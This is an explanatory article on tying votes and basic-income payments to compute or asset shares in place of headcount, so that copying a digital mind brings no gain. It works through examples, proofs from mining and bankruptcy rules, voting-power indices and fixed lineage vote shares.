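# Allocating Votes and Resources by Compute or Asset Shares Instead of by Person

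## How copying breaks entitlements counted by head

Modern democracies give out many entitlements by counting people. Every adult citizen has one vote, and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions, would give each person the same amount. This relies on people being plainly distinct from one another and on a new person taking nine months to make and many years to raise. A mind that ran on a computer would not have these limits. Whoever controlled the hardware could copy it about as easily as any other software, and each copy could claim its own vote and payment. One proposed answer is to attach votes and resources to fixed shares, or to holdings of computing power or other assets, so that nobody gains by spreading a share over more minds.

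A *digital mind* is a mind running on computer hardware that has, or may have, interests that count morally. In *Artificial Persons*, the philosophers Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) doubt that current AI systems have the capacities that make someone a person, but think that engineers may soon be able to design systems that do. A *copy* is a further running instance of a digital mind, with the memories, abilities and values that mind had when it was copied. A *lineage* is an original and all the copies descended from it. *Compute* is computing capacity, or the number of calculations performed over a period. Every copy needs compute to run, so the supply limits how many minds a lineage can keep running. A *party* is a person, firm, state or group of copies that holds resources and acts as one.

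A *headcount rule* gives every person one equal vote or payment. A *share-weighted rule* gives votes or payments in proportion to the share each party holds, regardless of how many minds are behind that share. Companies use this kind of rule when they give shareholders one vote per share of stock.

Votes and resources also need separate treatment. A vote has weight only relative to other votes, so every new voter dilutes all the existing ones. New recipients of a payment reduce everyone's share if the state divides a fixed fund. If the state instead promises a fixed sum per head, total spending rises and taxpayers bear the loss.

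### One copier among a hundred

Suppose a community of 99 biological humans and one digital mind gives each person one vote and an equal share of a fund that pays out 100,000 a month, or 1,000 each. The digital mind then makes 150 copies of itself, and the community counts each copy as a person. The original and its copies now hold 151 of the 250 votes, or 60.4 per cent. The monthly payment falls from 1,000 to 400 per person, and together they collect 60,400.

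| | Before copying | After 150 copies, headcount rule | After 150 copies, one fixed share per original person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage's part of the vote | 1% | 60.4% | 1% |
| Lineage's monthly income from the fund | 1,000 | 60,400 | 1,000 |
| Income per mind in the lineage | 1,000 | 400 | 6.62 |
| Income of each other person | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Income of the other 99 together | 99,000 | 39,600 | 99,000 |

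Under the share-weighted rule in the last column, the other 99 people lose nothing. The copies bear the loss, because they must each live on 6.62 a month unless they earn something.

The copier could have taken control with only 99 copies instead of 150, since that would have given it 100 of 199 votes, a bare majority. With 197 copies it would have had two thirds of the votes, enough to amend the constitution in many countries.

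Copying affects votes and money somewhat differently. The copier gains voting power when its copies agree with it, and an exact copy starts out with the same opinions. But each copy also receives its own 400, and if the copies keep that money, the original is 600 a month worse off than before. Copying to get more from the fund makes sense only if the lineage pools its income, or if the original cares about its copies' welfare about as much as its own.

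When copies pool their income, the incentive to make more depends on what each one costs to run. The 150 copies bring in an extra 59,400 a month, or 396 each, so the lineage gains if each costs less than that to run. If each copy cost 10 a month, the lineage would gain by adding copies until it had 895, when the payment would have fallen to about 100 per head.

If all 100 parties can copy at that price, no party gains by adding or removing a copy once each has 99 minds and the payment is 10.10. Each party then collects 1,000 a month and casts 1 per cent of the votes, as at the start, but spends 980 a month on running its 98 copies. A human with no means of copying would have about 10 a month and one vote in roughly 9,900. It is harder to say whether the 980 is wasted, because the copies may have lives worth living. That possibility also means the problem is not simply fraud.

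### Basic income, political equality and the freedom to reproduce

Shulman and Bostrom, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describe the general problem in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They first argue that manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as its output pays for it, so a population of digital minds could undergo, within a fraction of one human lifetime, changes that would take human populations centuries. They then consider three principles that many people accept together: the state should make transfer payments without discrimination, citizens should be political equals, and people should be free to decide whether and how often to reproduce.

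The first case is a tax-funded basic income that a state pays to make up for jobs lost to AI. If digital minds have at least as strong a claim to it as humans do, and multiply quickly, they soon exhaust the revenue the state can raise. An equal stipend must then fall below what a human needs to survive, towards the much smaller sum that keeps a digital mind running. Adjusting stipends to give equal benefits doesn't help humans either, because the money that buys a human one day of life might support a digital mind for a year. To avoid this outcome, the state must either favour humans over minds with equal moral status and greater need, or restrict digital minds' reproduction in ways that would violate reproductive liberty if applied to humans.

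Democratic principles would entitle a very large majority of digital minds to control the government, and with it transfer payments and the property rights system. This second conflict makes the first one worse, because even a careful formula for payments gives little protection while the votes that can change it are counted by head. In the community of 100, the lineage with 151 votes need not settle for 60,400 a month. It can vote to change how the fund is divided, or to tax the other 99, and spend the proceeds on hardware for more voters.

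*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that non-discrimination requires equal stipends. Many states pay disabled people benefits that others do not receive, and few people consider this unfair to the others. Similarly, if humans need more than digital minds to survive, a government may pay them more. The objection is sound about the size of each payment, but it does not address the growth in the number of recipients. If a human in the example needs 500 a month and a digital mind needs 10, the fund can no longer meet everyone's needs once the lineage grows past 5,050 members.

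The same commentary points out that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence for the assumption that digital minds will be cheap to sustain. That doubt matters for payments, because nobody would make a copy to collect a stipend if running the copy cost more than the stipend. It matters less for votes, because a party might well run copies at a loss if their votes put it in government.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that once anyone can mass-produce reliable supporters for a cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or control the creation of such minds. They also suggest that a universal safety net would require rules on reproduction in the short run for digital minds, but only in the very long run for humans.

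### Why human births seldom raised the problem

Human groups with large families also gain votes over time. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), a defence of markets and democracy as institutions for the far future, Goldstein and Salib give two reasons why this has not broken elections. Producing more humans is costly, and parents have little control over the details of their children's politics. A couple who had ten children to win votes would pay for ten upbringings and wait about eighteen years for the first ballot, with no assurance that any of the children would vote as they wished. A copy is mature as soon as it is made and shares the views of its original. AI developers can also build new minds to hold whatever views a customer wants, so even a human with no copies could acquire a bloc of loyal voters.

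Goldstein and Salib see two dangers in letting each copy of an AI vote. AI votes could far outnumber human votes, whatever the AIs wanted. And any human or AI could create voters who shared its preferences, so whoever bought the most compute would get the most votes. In the extreme case this amounts to buying elections, which they argue would destroy much of what makes democracy useful. A government that depends on a broad majority has reason to supply goods that benefit most people, and its promises to share wealth are credible because the beneficiaries can vote it out. Both advantages disappear if a single buyer supplies the majority, because the government then has to please only that buyer.

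They see no comparable threat to markets. An AI that serves its owner lets the owner do more, much as trading software already lets one person direct millions of transactions a day. Markets differ from elections partly because they weight buyers by the money they spend. A buyer who becomes 151 buyers has no more money than before, apart from what the new ones earn. In an election by headcount, the same copying multiplies a voter's weight by 151.

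### How many persons are there?

A headcount rule also requires officials to know how many persons there are. For humans, counting bodies is usually enough. With exact copies the number is unclear, and Shulman and Bostrom allow that such a copy might be a new person or just another instance of the original. If the 151 minds in the example are all one person, a headcount rule should give them one vote between them. But their experiences differ from the moment of copying, and after some years they may disagree about many things, including politics. One person, one vote requires discrete, countable persons, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar observe, and systems that copy themselves and merge again do not fit that description.

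*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) extends the point with a "fission-fusion monster", an AI as capable as a human that can divide and merge at will. It is one entity on 31 October and splits into a million the next day. Each of the million applies for unemployment benefit and receives a cookie. On 2 November they all vote for their favourite candidate, and on 3 November they merge back into one being with a million cookies.

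Copying for money was doubtful in the example because the copies would have to agree to pool the proceeds. Merging removes that obstacle, since the proceeds end up with one owner. It also weakens the copies' claim to support, because a mind that will exist for two days does not have a lifetime of needs. A waiting period before new minds could vote or draw benefits would stop such short-lived copies from qualifying, though a patient party could keep its copies running for longer. Share-weighted rules do not require counting minds, because they assign weight to holdings.

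### Four responses

A society that expects easy copying can limit it, for instance with a quota, or allow it but deny copies the vote. It can also divide the original's single vote among the copies, so that their total weight stays the same. Or it can weight votes by resources, such as compute or other assets, because a party does not gain resources merely by dividing them among more minds. Goldstein and Salib also consider mixtures, such as a cap on the combined vote of all AIs.

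Denying digital people the vote is closest to present law. By default they would have no legally protected rights, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes. An Ohio bill, House Bill 469, would bar any legal personhood for AI systems, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*. How much harm the policy does depends on the kind of mind it excludes. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, a digital mind cognitively similar to an ordinary adult. Emma lives under laws and economic rules, as everyone else does, and seems to have the same interest in shaping them, but may not vote, own property or even develop political views.

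The public may not agree soon on whether digital minds exist or should have civil rights. In the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median forecasts were that, ten years after the first digital mind, 60 per cent of citizens would believe such minds exist and 30 per cent would favour giving them civil rights beyond basic protection from harm. About fifty people answered these questions, and their estimates varied widely.

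Bostrom and Shulman ask lawmakers to consider the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. On that principle, the hundred-and-fiftieth copy has the same moral status as the original, so nobody can justify excluding it by calling it a lesser being. But they deny that equal status always requires equal treatment. For example, a state might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to remove the incentive to produce them.

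Shulman and Bostrom test whether such a rule is fair by asking whether people would accept it for humans with the same abilities. If anyone could pour garden debris into a reactor and take out a baby every few minutes, societies would surely restrict the practice, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond for each child's needs. If humans could duplicate themselves at will, voters would want constitutional changes to stop the richest duplicators from winning every election. The test supports rules that apply to anyone able to copy, human or digital, but it does not support a rule that shuts out a single, uncopied mind like Emma because she runs on a computer.

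## Why only proportional weights withstand splitting

Even when votes are tied to holdings, whether a party gains by copying itself depends on how a mind's votes increase with its holding. A society could give each mind votes in proportion to its compute, in proportion to the square root of its compute, or one vote per unit up to a limit. A party with enough copies can get around the square-root rule and the limit, but not the proportional rule.

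Write f(r) for the weight of a mind that holds r units, and suppose that weights are never negative. A party with a + b units can leave them all with one mind, which then has weight f(a + b). Or it can divide them between two minds, which together have f(a) + f(b). Splitting brings no gain if f(a) + f(b) is never more than f(a + b), and merging brings no gain if it is never less. If neither is to pay, the two must be equal for all amounts:

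f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b)

The only rules that satisfy this equation have the form f(r) = cr, where c is a fixed number of votes per unit. The proof takes five steps.

1. Let a and b both be zero. Then f(0) = f(0) + f(0), so f(0) = 0, and a mind that holds nothing has no weight.
2. Call the weight of one unit c. Two units weigh f(1) + f(1) = 2c, three weigh 3c, and n units weigh nc.
3. Divide one unit equally among n minds. Their weights add up to c, so each has c/n. A mind with m of these pieces has weight cm/n, which proves the rule for every fraction.
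4. A larger holding never weighs less than a smaller one. If s is greater than r, then f(s) = f(r) + f(s − r), and the last term is not negative.
5. Some numbers, such as the square root of 2, are not fractions, but fractions lie as close to them as we like on both sides. Since the root lies between 1.414 and 1.415, its weight lies between 1.414c and 1.415c. Closer fractions narrow the gap until only c times the root remains.

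The fourth step requires that weights are never negative. *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005) points out that some condition of this kind is unavoidable, because some strange functions satisfy the equation without following a straight line. These functions have no practical importance here. If a registry counts holdings in whole units, the second step is already sufficient.

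### A hundred units under five rules

The table shows the total weight of a party that holds 100 units and spreads them evenly over one, four or a hundred minds. Other parties' weights don't change when this party redistributes its units, so a higher total always gives it a larger share of the vote.

| Weight of each mind | 1 mind | 4 minds | 100 minds | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote, whatever it holds | 1 | 4 | 100 | Splitting |
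| Square root of its units | 10 | 20 | 100 | Splitting |
| One vote per unit, at most 10 | 10 | 40 | 100 | Splitting |
| One vote per unit | 100 | 100 | 100 | Neither |
| Square of its units | 10,000 | 2,500 | 100 | Merging |

Square-root weights appeal to people who want large holders to count for more than small ones, but not in full proportion. However, holders can gain votes by splitting their holdings among several identities. Quadratic voting has the same weakness. Buying n votes takes n² credits, so a hundred credits buy ten votes for one buyer but a hundred votes if split evenly among a hundred buyers.

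Under squared weights, no one gains by splitting, but parties do gain by pooling. Suppose ten parties hold 100 units each, giving each a tenth of the vote. If two of them pool their units in one account, its weight is 40,000 against 80,000 for the other eight combined, and the pair's share rises from a fifth to a third. The others then have a strong reason to pool as well. The rule also penalises minds that copy themselves for innocent reasons. If a mind made one copy and gave it half of its units, the two together would have half the mind's original weight.

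Votes must also be divisible. Suppose the society gives one vote for every ten units and rounds each mind's total to the nearest whole vote, with halves rounded up. A party with 100 units gets ten votes as one mind, but twenty votes if it splits into twenty minds with five units each. Ju and colleagues note that no rule meets their conditions if awards have to be whole numbers.

### Caps and progressive scales

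A cap or a progressive tax works only if officials know who stands behind each account. Suppose every holder pays nothing on the first 10 units and half of everything above that. A mind with 100 units owes 45, but if it splits into ten minds with 10 units each, they owe nothing.

Economists have studied this problem for bankrupt firms, where a court must divide too little money among the creditors. De Frutos (1999), in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, gives an example based on the Talmud rule. When a firm is worth less than half of what it owes, this rule pays all creditors equally, except that nobody receives more than half of their claim. With claims of 100, 200, 300 and 400 and a firm worth 400, the largest creditor receives 125. If that creditor splits into two creditors with claims of 200 each, they receive 87.5 each, or 175 together. A bank could do this by transferring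 part of its claim to a subsidiary.

Checking identities would expose a human who opened nine accounts under false names, but not nine real copies, because each copy is who it says it is. To enforce a cap on a lineage, the registry would need records of descent and a rule that treats all descendants as one holder.

Even then, large holders could get round the cap by passing units to unrelated small ones. Ju and colleagues show how this works under a rule that pays creditors equally but never more than they are owed. Three creditors with claims of 1, 3 and 3 share 6, and receive 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If one of the larger creditors first passes a unit of its claim to the smallest, the claims become 2, 2 and 3, and everyone receives 2. The two who made the transfer together receive 4 instead of 3.5 and can share the gain, without using a false name or creating a new account.

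### An equal vote for every mind

The equation also shows that three conditions cannot all hold:

- every mind has the same positive vote;
- anyone can copy a mind freely;
- no party gains votes by copying.

If each mind has v votes, a party with n minds has nv votes. Since v is positive, a party with one mind gains votes by making even one copy of it.

Votes can be unequal and still reward copying. The first step of the proof shows that a mind without holdings must have no weight, so any guaranteed minimum brings back the gain from copying. If each mind had one basic vote plus one for each unit it held, a party with 100 units would have 101 votes as one mind and 200 as a hundred minds. De Frutos proves the corresponding result for creditors. If someone with a claim of zero received anything, another creditor could split off a few zero claims and collect more.

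Equal division fails only when claimants can split into several claimants. Ju and colleagues first consider a fixed set of claimants who can transfer claims to one another. Equal division withstands these transfers because each share doesn't depend on claims. Under some further conditions, such as giving equal amounts when all claims are equal, the only rules that remain are equal division, proportional division and weighted averages of the two. Once claimants can also split, only proportional division remains. Human electorates are close to the fixed case, since a voter can give money away but cannot become two voters.

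A society must therefore give up either equal votes or free copying. A fee for registering each new mind would deter only parties that valued an extra vote at less than the fee.

Proportional weights withstand splitting only if copying creates no new units. If the state gave every new mind a starting grant of 10 units, each copy would bring its lineage 10 more votes.

### Proofs for miners and creditors

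The argument so far assumes that a mind's weight depends only on its own holding. Several published proofs drop that assumption and let each award depend on everyone's holdings.

In *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019) study payments to miners, whose computers compete to add the next block of transactions to a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. They set five conditions for a rule that turns each miner's computing power into an expected reward. Rewards are never negative, they add up to the whole sum available, and they do not depend on miners' names. A miner cannot gain by splitting its power among several accounts, and a group cannot make all its members better off by merging and sharing the reward in proportion to the power each contributed. The only rule that meets all five conditions is to reward each miner in proportion to its computing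 power.

A small case illustrates the proof. Suppose one large miner has three units of computing power and seven small miners have one unit each. If the large miner splits into three, there are ten identical miners, and each must receive a tenth. So if the large miner received less than three tenths before, it would gain by splitting. If it received more, three of the ten identical miners could gain by merging into one large miner. It must therefore receive exactly three tenths. Chen and colleagues extend this step by step to any number of large miners.

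If the rule may hold back part of the reward, proportional payment is no longer the only option. One alternative pays miners in proportion to their computing power unless one miner has more than half of the total, in which case that miner gets its proportional share and everyone else gets nothing. A miner cannot gain by splitting under this rule, so resistance to splitting does not by itself make a rule fair. Chen and colleagues exclude this rule with a stricter condition on merging, under which no group can merge in a way that makes some members better off and none worse off. All the remaining rules divide the money paid out in proportion to computing power. The fraction of the reward paid out may depend on total power but must not fall as the total grows, or a miner could gain by leaving machines switched off.

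Leshno and Strack (2020) show that a protocol must have the same reward scheme as Bitcoin if it meets just three conditions: miners are anonymous, they have no incentive to consolidate, and they have no incentive to take on false identities. Under that scheme, a miner's chance of winning a block is proportional to its computing power.

Both teams find that the result breaks down if miners dislike risk, because Bitcoin pays the whole reward for a block to one winner. Two equal miners who merge and share the reward equally each double their chance of being paid but receive half as much, which a cautious miner prefers. Chen and colleagues prove that no such lottery can remove this incentive to merge without creating an incentive to split, unless it never pays anyone. The problem disappears if each miner receives a fixed fraction of every reward. A state that paid income on compute shares should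 likewise pay everyone a regular dividend instead of drawing one winner.

For bankrupt firms, de Frutos derives the proportional rule from fewer assumptions. The rule must pay out everything the firm is worth, in amounts that are never negative, and no creditor may gain by splitting or merging claims. These conditions imply that equal claims are treated equally, so de Frutos does not have to assume it. Ju and colleagues show that if there are at least three potential claimants, it is enough to rule out gains from two claimants merging or one splitting in two.

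Ju and colleagues also allow claims to several kinds of asset. A rule can then average a party's shares of the different assets, with weights that do not depend on who holds what. If compute and land counted equally, a party with 10 per cent of the compute and 2 per cent of the land would have 6 per cent of the vote, however many minds it had.

*Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems* (Calleja and Llerena Garrés, 2022) studies the version closest to copying, in which claimants can merge only if they are identical and split only into identical claimants. Preventing gains from these moves is a much weaker safeguard, since it does not forbid gains from unequal splits, but it still forces the proportional rule when all claims are positive fractions or whole numbers. The result extends to every possible claim if we also require either that a larger claim never brings a smaller award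 or that awards do not jump when claims change slightly, both of which are mild conditions. A society that wanted only to stop people from gaining by dividing a holding equally among exact copies, or by merging those copies, would thus end up with much the same rule.

### Weight and power

A party with 10 per cent of the votes does not necessarily have 10 per cent of the influence over decisions. Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a motion needs 51. A can pass it with either B or C, but B and C cannot pass it without A. B therefore has no more influence than C, despite having 49 times as many votes.

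The *Banzhaf index* measures this kind of power. A voter is critical to a winning group if the group would no longer have enough votes without that voter. A voter's index is the number of groups to which that voter is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all voters. Here the winning groups are AB, AC and ABC. A is critical to all three, B only to AB, and C only to AC. The sum is five, so A has 60 per cent of the power and B and C have 20 per cent each. Researchers have applied the index to bodies such as the IMF.

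A voter's *Shapley–Shubik index* is the probability that their votes bring a group up to the number required when voters join it one at a time, with every order equally likely.

Splitting can change both indices even when weights are proportional. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which one of three voters with two votes each splits into two voters with one vote each. The effect depends on how many of the six votes a motion needs to pass.

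| Votes needed | Power before the split, either index | Combined Banzhaf power after | Combined Shapley–Shubik power after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 25% | 16.7% |
| 6 | 33.3% | 50% | 50% |

When a voter splits in two, the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices of voting power can move in opposite directions. Suppose one voter has two votes, four others have one each, and a motion needs five votes to pass. If the larger voter splits into two voters with one vote each, their combined power is lower than the original voter's on the Shapley–Shubik index (33.3 per cent, down from 40) but higher on the Banzhaf index (33.3 per cent, up from 29.4).

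Aziz and colleagues prove that a voter cannot more than double its power on either index by splitting its weight between two identities. Splitting can also reduce the voter's power, and by a much larger factor. Among nine voters, a bad split can cut a voter's Shapley–Shubik power to a fifth of what it was.

They also show that deciding whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* (Rey and Rothe, 2013) shows that the problem is probably even harder for the Shapley–Shubik index and for a variant of the Banzhaf index. These results offer weak protection because they concern the worst cases. When weights are small whole numbers, Aziz and colleagues' algorithm can try every split into a few identities. Even when the other voters have large weights, good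 estimates of power may be enough to find a profitable split.

### When copies vote as a bloc

These calculations treat the new identities as separate voters who may take opposite sides. If copies always vote together, splitting a holding has no effect on decisions under proportional weights. Whether a motion passes depends on the total weight in favour, which is the same whether one mind casts two votes or two copies cast one each. In the example that needs all six votes, the party could block any motion both before and after it split. Its index rises to 50 per cent only because the calculation now includes four voters with a veto instead of three.

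The rise matters if money depends on the index. Aziz and colleagues have in mind groups that divide their joint earnings according to measured power. When every vote is necessary, all voters have equal power, so each receives an equal share of the earnings. A party that split its two votes among 98 identities would collect 98 per cent of the earnings. Payments should therefore be proportional to holdings, even where power seems the fairer measure of each party's contribution.

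Splitting also matters if the copies come to disagree. Suppose a party has three of five votes and two other voters have one each. Under majority rule the party decides everything, so its Banzhaf index is 100 per cent. If it divides its votes among three copies that later vote independently, there are five equal voters, and the three copies together have 60 per cent of the power. A party that wants to keep control therefore has reason to make copies that will not change their minds, or to leave all the votes with one copy.

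Proportional weights do not stop separate parties from gaining power by acting together. If ten parties each hold a tenth of the units, any six that agree to vote together can decide every question that needs a simple majority, even though their combined weight is still only 60 per cent.

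## Voting shares fixed at a date and divided among copies

A lineage can divide the vote itself among its members, instead of compute or assets. Every person living on a chosen date receives one vote, and the state issues no more after that. Anyone who later makes a copy must share their vote with it. As with any proportional weights, copying therefore doesn't increase a lineage's total voting power.

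In 2013, *Ideas wanted*, a Future of Humanity Institute post on the forum LessWrong, asked what would happen to democracy in a world of *ems*, human minds emulated in software. One commenter proposed that everyone who had a vote that day should keep it, and that anyone who made a copy, "electronic or flesh", should divide their voting power with it. The commenter added that if copies start out with the same politics as their originals, the balance of opinion shifts only when someone changes their mind.

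Shulman and Bostrom mention the same arrangement in 2020 as a constitutional change a society might make if humans could duplicate themselves. A later forum essay, *3. Uploading*, gives one vote to each human who once had a biological body. An upload is a mind scanned from a brain into a computer. If the scan destroys the brain, the upload inherits the person's vote; otherwise, the two share it. Further copies share the same vote, under rules the essay leaves open. *After Alignment*, a December 2023 dialogue between Dearnaley and Herd, discusses a scheme that gives uploads one vote per original human and gives AIs and animals none. Dearnaley had assumed for years that AIs would have more votes than humans, in proportion to the logarithm of their intelligence.

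### Keeping the register

Officials must first list who holds a vote on the start date. If they announce the date in advance, a party can make 99 copies of itself the night before, register a hundred votes, and keep them permanently. Legislators could prevent this by choosing a date in the past, or by registering existing copies as a single lineage.

Legislators must also decide which digital minds are persons. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) expects engineers to build systems that have experiences as rich as ours according to some reasonable theories of consciousness and no experiences according to others. Denying such systems rights may wrong real persons, but granting them rights may sacrifice human interests for machines that have no interests. Under an ordinary franchise, legislators can later add voters they wrongly left out.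 If the total number of voting shares is fixed, they would have to take voting weight from existing holders to do so.

Suppose Ada has one vote and makes one copy, Ben, who then makes 98 copies of himself. If each mind divides only its own share with the copies it makes, Ada keeps half a vote and Ben's branch has the other half. If the registry instead divides the vote equally among the whole lineage, Ben's branch has 99 per cent of it. Equal division protects outsiders, because the lineage still has only one vote in total, but it lets one branch outvote the rest of the lineage by making more copies.

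Division by branch avoids this, though it makes weights depend on the order of events. If a mind makes ten copies one after another and gives each half of its remaining share, it ends up with 1/1,024 of a vote, while its first copy has half a vote. If it makes all ten at once and divides its vote equally, each of the eleven minds has 1/11 of a vote.

The registry also needs a rule for what counts as a copy. *Futures with Digital Minds* lists parallel instances, moves between machines and dormant copies among the reasons digital minds are hard to count. Fixed shares make it unnecessary to count minds across society, but the copies within each lineage must still be counted. If a dormant backup holds half of its lineage's vote, that half goes unused. Restricting the vote to running copies would avoid this, but it would let whoever controls the power supply on election day decide which copies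 vote.

Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could secretly copy a digital mind against its will inside a private computer. Under simple division, a thief who copied Ada would take half her vote. The law could prevent this by dividing a vote only with its holder's consent and taking the stolen copy's share from the thief's own vote. A commenter in the 2013 discussion proposed a harsher penalty for people who illegally copied themselves, under which they would lose all their rights and property to the clone. Another replied that an em has no reason, before copying, to care more about the original than about the copy, which would make the penalty a weak deterrent.

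Bostrom and Shulman suggest finding hidden copies with a digital inspector that has full access to a machine, reports whether a crime is taking place and then discards its memories of the visit. They add that cryptography may make some things easier to hide. Under a lineage rule, however, hidden copies do no harm to other voters because they get no votes from the register, so inspection would mainly protect the copies themselves.

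As copies diverge, they may want to vote differently. If each casts its own fraction, a lineage of a hundred that splits 51 to 49 adds 0.51 of a vote to one side and 0.49 to the other. If the lineage holds an internal ballot and casts a single vote, the majority of 51 decides the whole vote. Fractional voting represents dissenting copies better, but a copy's share stays the same however much it diverges. After fifty years with its own career and politics, it still has a hundredth of a vote, while a neighbour who never made a copy has a whole one. Whether that wrongs the copy depends on what equality among persons requires.

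One participant in the 2013 discussion objected that a hundredth of one's property, vote and guaranteed minimum income might be too little to survive on. This is a strong objection to dividing the minimum income, but not to dividing the vote, because a mind does not need a full vote to survive. A state could divide votes by lineage and still base each mind's support on its needs.

When copies merge, their shares can be added together. A mind that splits into a million copies and reunites after an election has had one vote throughout. Mergers between lineages are harder to handle because they give one mind two votes. A rich mind could collect votes by paying others to merge with it, but cancelling the extra votes would penalise people who merged for other reasons.

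People might also gain votes by deleting copies. Suppose Ada has shared her vote with 99 copies, and the share of any copy that ceases to exist returns to her. If she controls the hardware, she can delete the copies that disagree with her and cast their shares herself. The share could instead lapse or go to an heir the copy had chosen, which would give Ada less reason to delete it. Deletion might be common, since Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to erase obsolete minds and run newer ones on the same hardware.

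### Children, newcomers and minds without ancestors

A fixed total of votes must also allow for human deaths. Suppose a community has 99 humans and one digital mind. If votes lapse at death and children receive none, the digital mind and its copies will hold the only vote once the last of the 99 has died. To prevent this, either the humans' votes must pass to heirs or their children must receive new ones.

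Giving each child a new vote preserves the present franchise, but is safe only while raising a child remains slow and expensive. If children instead inherit their parents' votes, the total stays fixed, but votes become unequal even among people who have never copied themselves. Suppose everyone starts with one vote, children divide their parents' votes equally, and people marry into families of the same size as their own. After three generations, a descendant has eight votes if each couple had one child and 8/27 of a vote if each couple had three, a 27-fold difference.

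The commenter's phrase "electronic or flesh" could mean that living parents share their votes with their children. A couple and their three adult children would then share two votes, or 0.4 each. Parents would lose political weight by having children, which many people would regard as a penalty on reproduction.

Immigrants have no ancestor on the register. If each immigrant received a new vote, a citizen could gain votes by making copies abroad and bringing them in as immigrants. If immigrants received no votes, they and their descendants would live permanently under laws made by others. Giving one vote to each foreign lineage would avoid both problems, but officials would need reliable records from the other country.

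A mind designed from scratch has no ancestor whose vote it could share. If its maker had to share a vote with it, a person who designed a thousand minds would be left with almost no vote, and a company would have none to share. The state could grant one vote to each new model, to be divided among all its instances, but developers could then register trivial variants as new models. The state could also grant votes only to minds whose creation is as slow, costly and unpredictable as raising a child. That would remove the incentive to manufacture voters, but it would also exclude any person who had been made quickly.

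The LessWrong post *personhood for digital minds is good* doubts that digital minds should have the vote yet, because there are no tools against *sybil attacks*, in which one party poses as many. It defends a status like that of corporations, which can take part in markets and lobby officials but cannot vote. Dividing a fixed voting share among all copies in a lineage would stop such attacks by copying, but it would not settle what to do about newly designed minds.

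If these minds receive no voting shares, the people present on the start date and their heirs keep all political power, however small a minority they become. An expiry date would help only if someone other than the existing holders had a say in what came next.

### Fixed weights for countries

MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, apply fixed voting shares to states. They consider the possibility that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do essentially all the economically useful work humans do, becomes a world government in practice. They argue that this possibility strengthens the case for a project run by a coalition of democracies in which each country's voting weight is fixed. They hold this view weakly and do not claim that such a project would be best overall.

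MacAskill and Hadshar reject one person, one vote because they think AGI would make rapid population growth possible, through digital citizens or artificial wombs and robots that raise children. The country that grew fastest could then seize power. One country, one vote would avoid this, but about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. They consider that arbitrary and undemocratic, and think weighted votes would be easier for the United States to accept.

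MacAskill and Hadshar concede that weights which are proportionate at first could become very disproportionate. For example, two countries might each start with 100 million people and 10 per cent of the votes. If one then adds 9.9 billion digital citizens, each of its people will have a hundredth of the voting weight of a person in the other. They would therefore make the first arrangement temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years.

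A companion proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), would allocate votes by equity in the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the eight other founding members 15 per cent between them, although those eight together have more people than the United States. Countries that agree to stop training frontier models would share 10 per cent, half of it equally and half by population. The other 23 per cent would be for sale to new members, including companies, though only countries could vote. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The arrangement would last until 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever came first.

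Only 5 per cent of this allocation depends on headcount, because countries share that part by population. It would need census figures from a fixed date, or a country could enlarge its portion by adding digital citizens.

Fixing each country's share of the vote does not stop copying from changing election results within countries. In a published reply to MacAskill and Hadshar, the commenter Ebenezer Dukakis argued that the factions that multiply fastest could take control of each democracy and, through it, of the project. People often agree more with some foreigners than with many of their compatriots, so one faction might do this in several countries at once. The objection is especially serious for a plan that gives the United States 52 per cent of the vote, because a faction that gained a majority there by copying its members could settle most questions without winning an election anywhere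 else.

Member states could guard against this by using lineage shares in their own elections. Dukakis instead recommends a system of global governance that can withstand as many simultaneous failures as possible.

### Waiting periods and discounts for similarity

Two other proposals would give copies more voting weight as they became different people. One participant in the 2013 discussion suggested giving new copies a vote after a moderate period, as children now wait 18 years. Another pointed out that designers could make ems that never diverged. If a copy costs 10 a month to run, someone willing to wait 18 years would pay 2,160 per vote, or nothing if the copy earns enough to cover its running costs.

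The law would also have to specify whether to count calendar years or years as the mind experiences them. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would experience 18 years in less than a week. If the law counted calendar years, the same mind would experience a wait of 18,000 years. Someone in the discussion asked whether an em running at ten times human speed should have ten times the votes, since a four-year government would last forty years for it. One reply was that if ems could buy speed, this would give more power to the rich.

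A test of how much copies have diverged could replace the waiting period, but the participant who proposed waiting thought a required percentage of difference would be too easy to cheat. Another participant objected that if a government prescribed how copies must differ so that they would vote differently, it might as well set policy itself.

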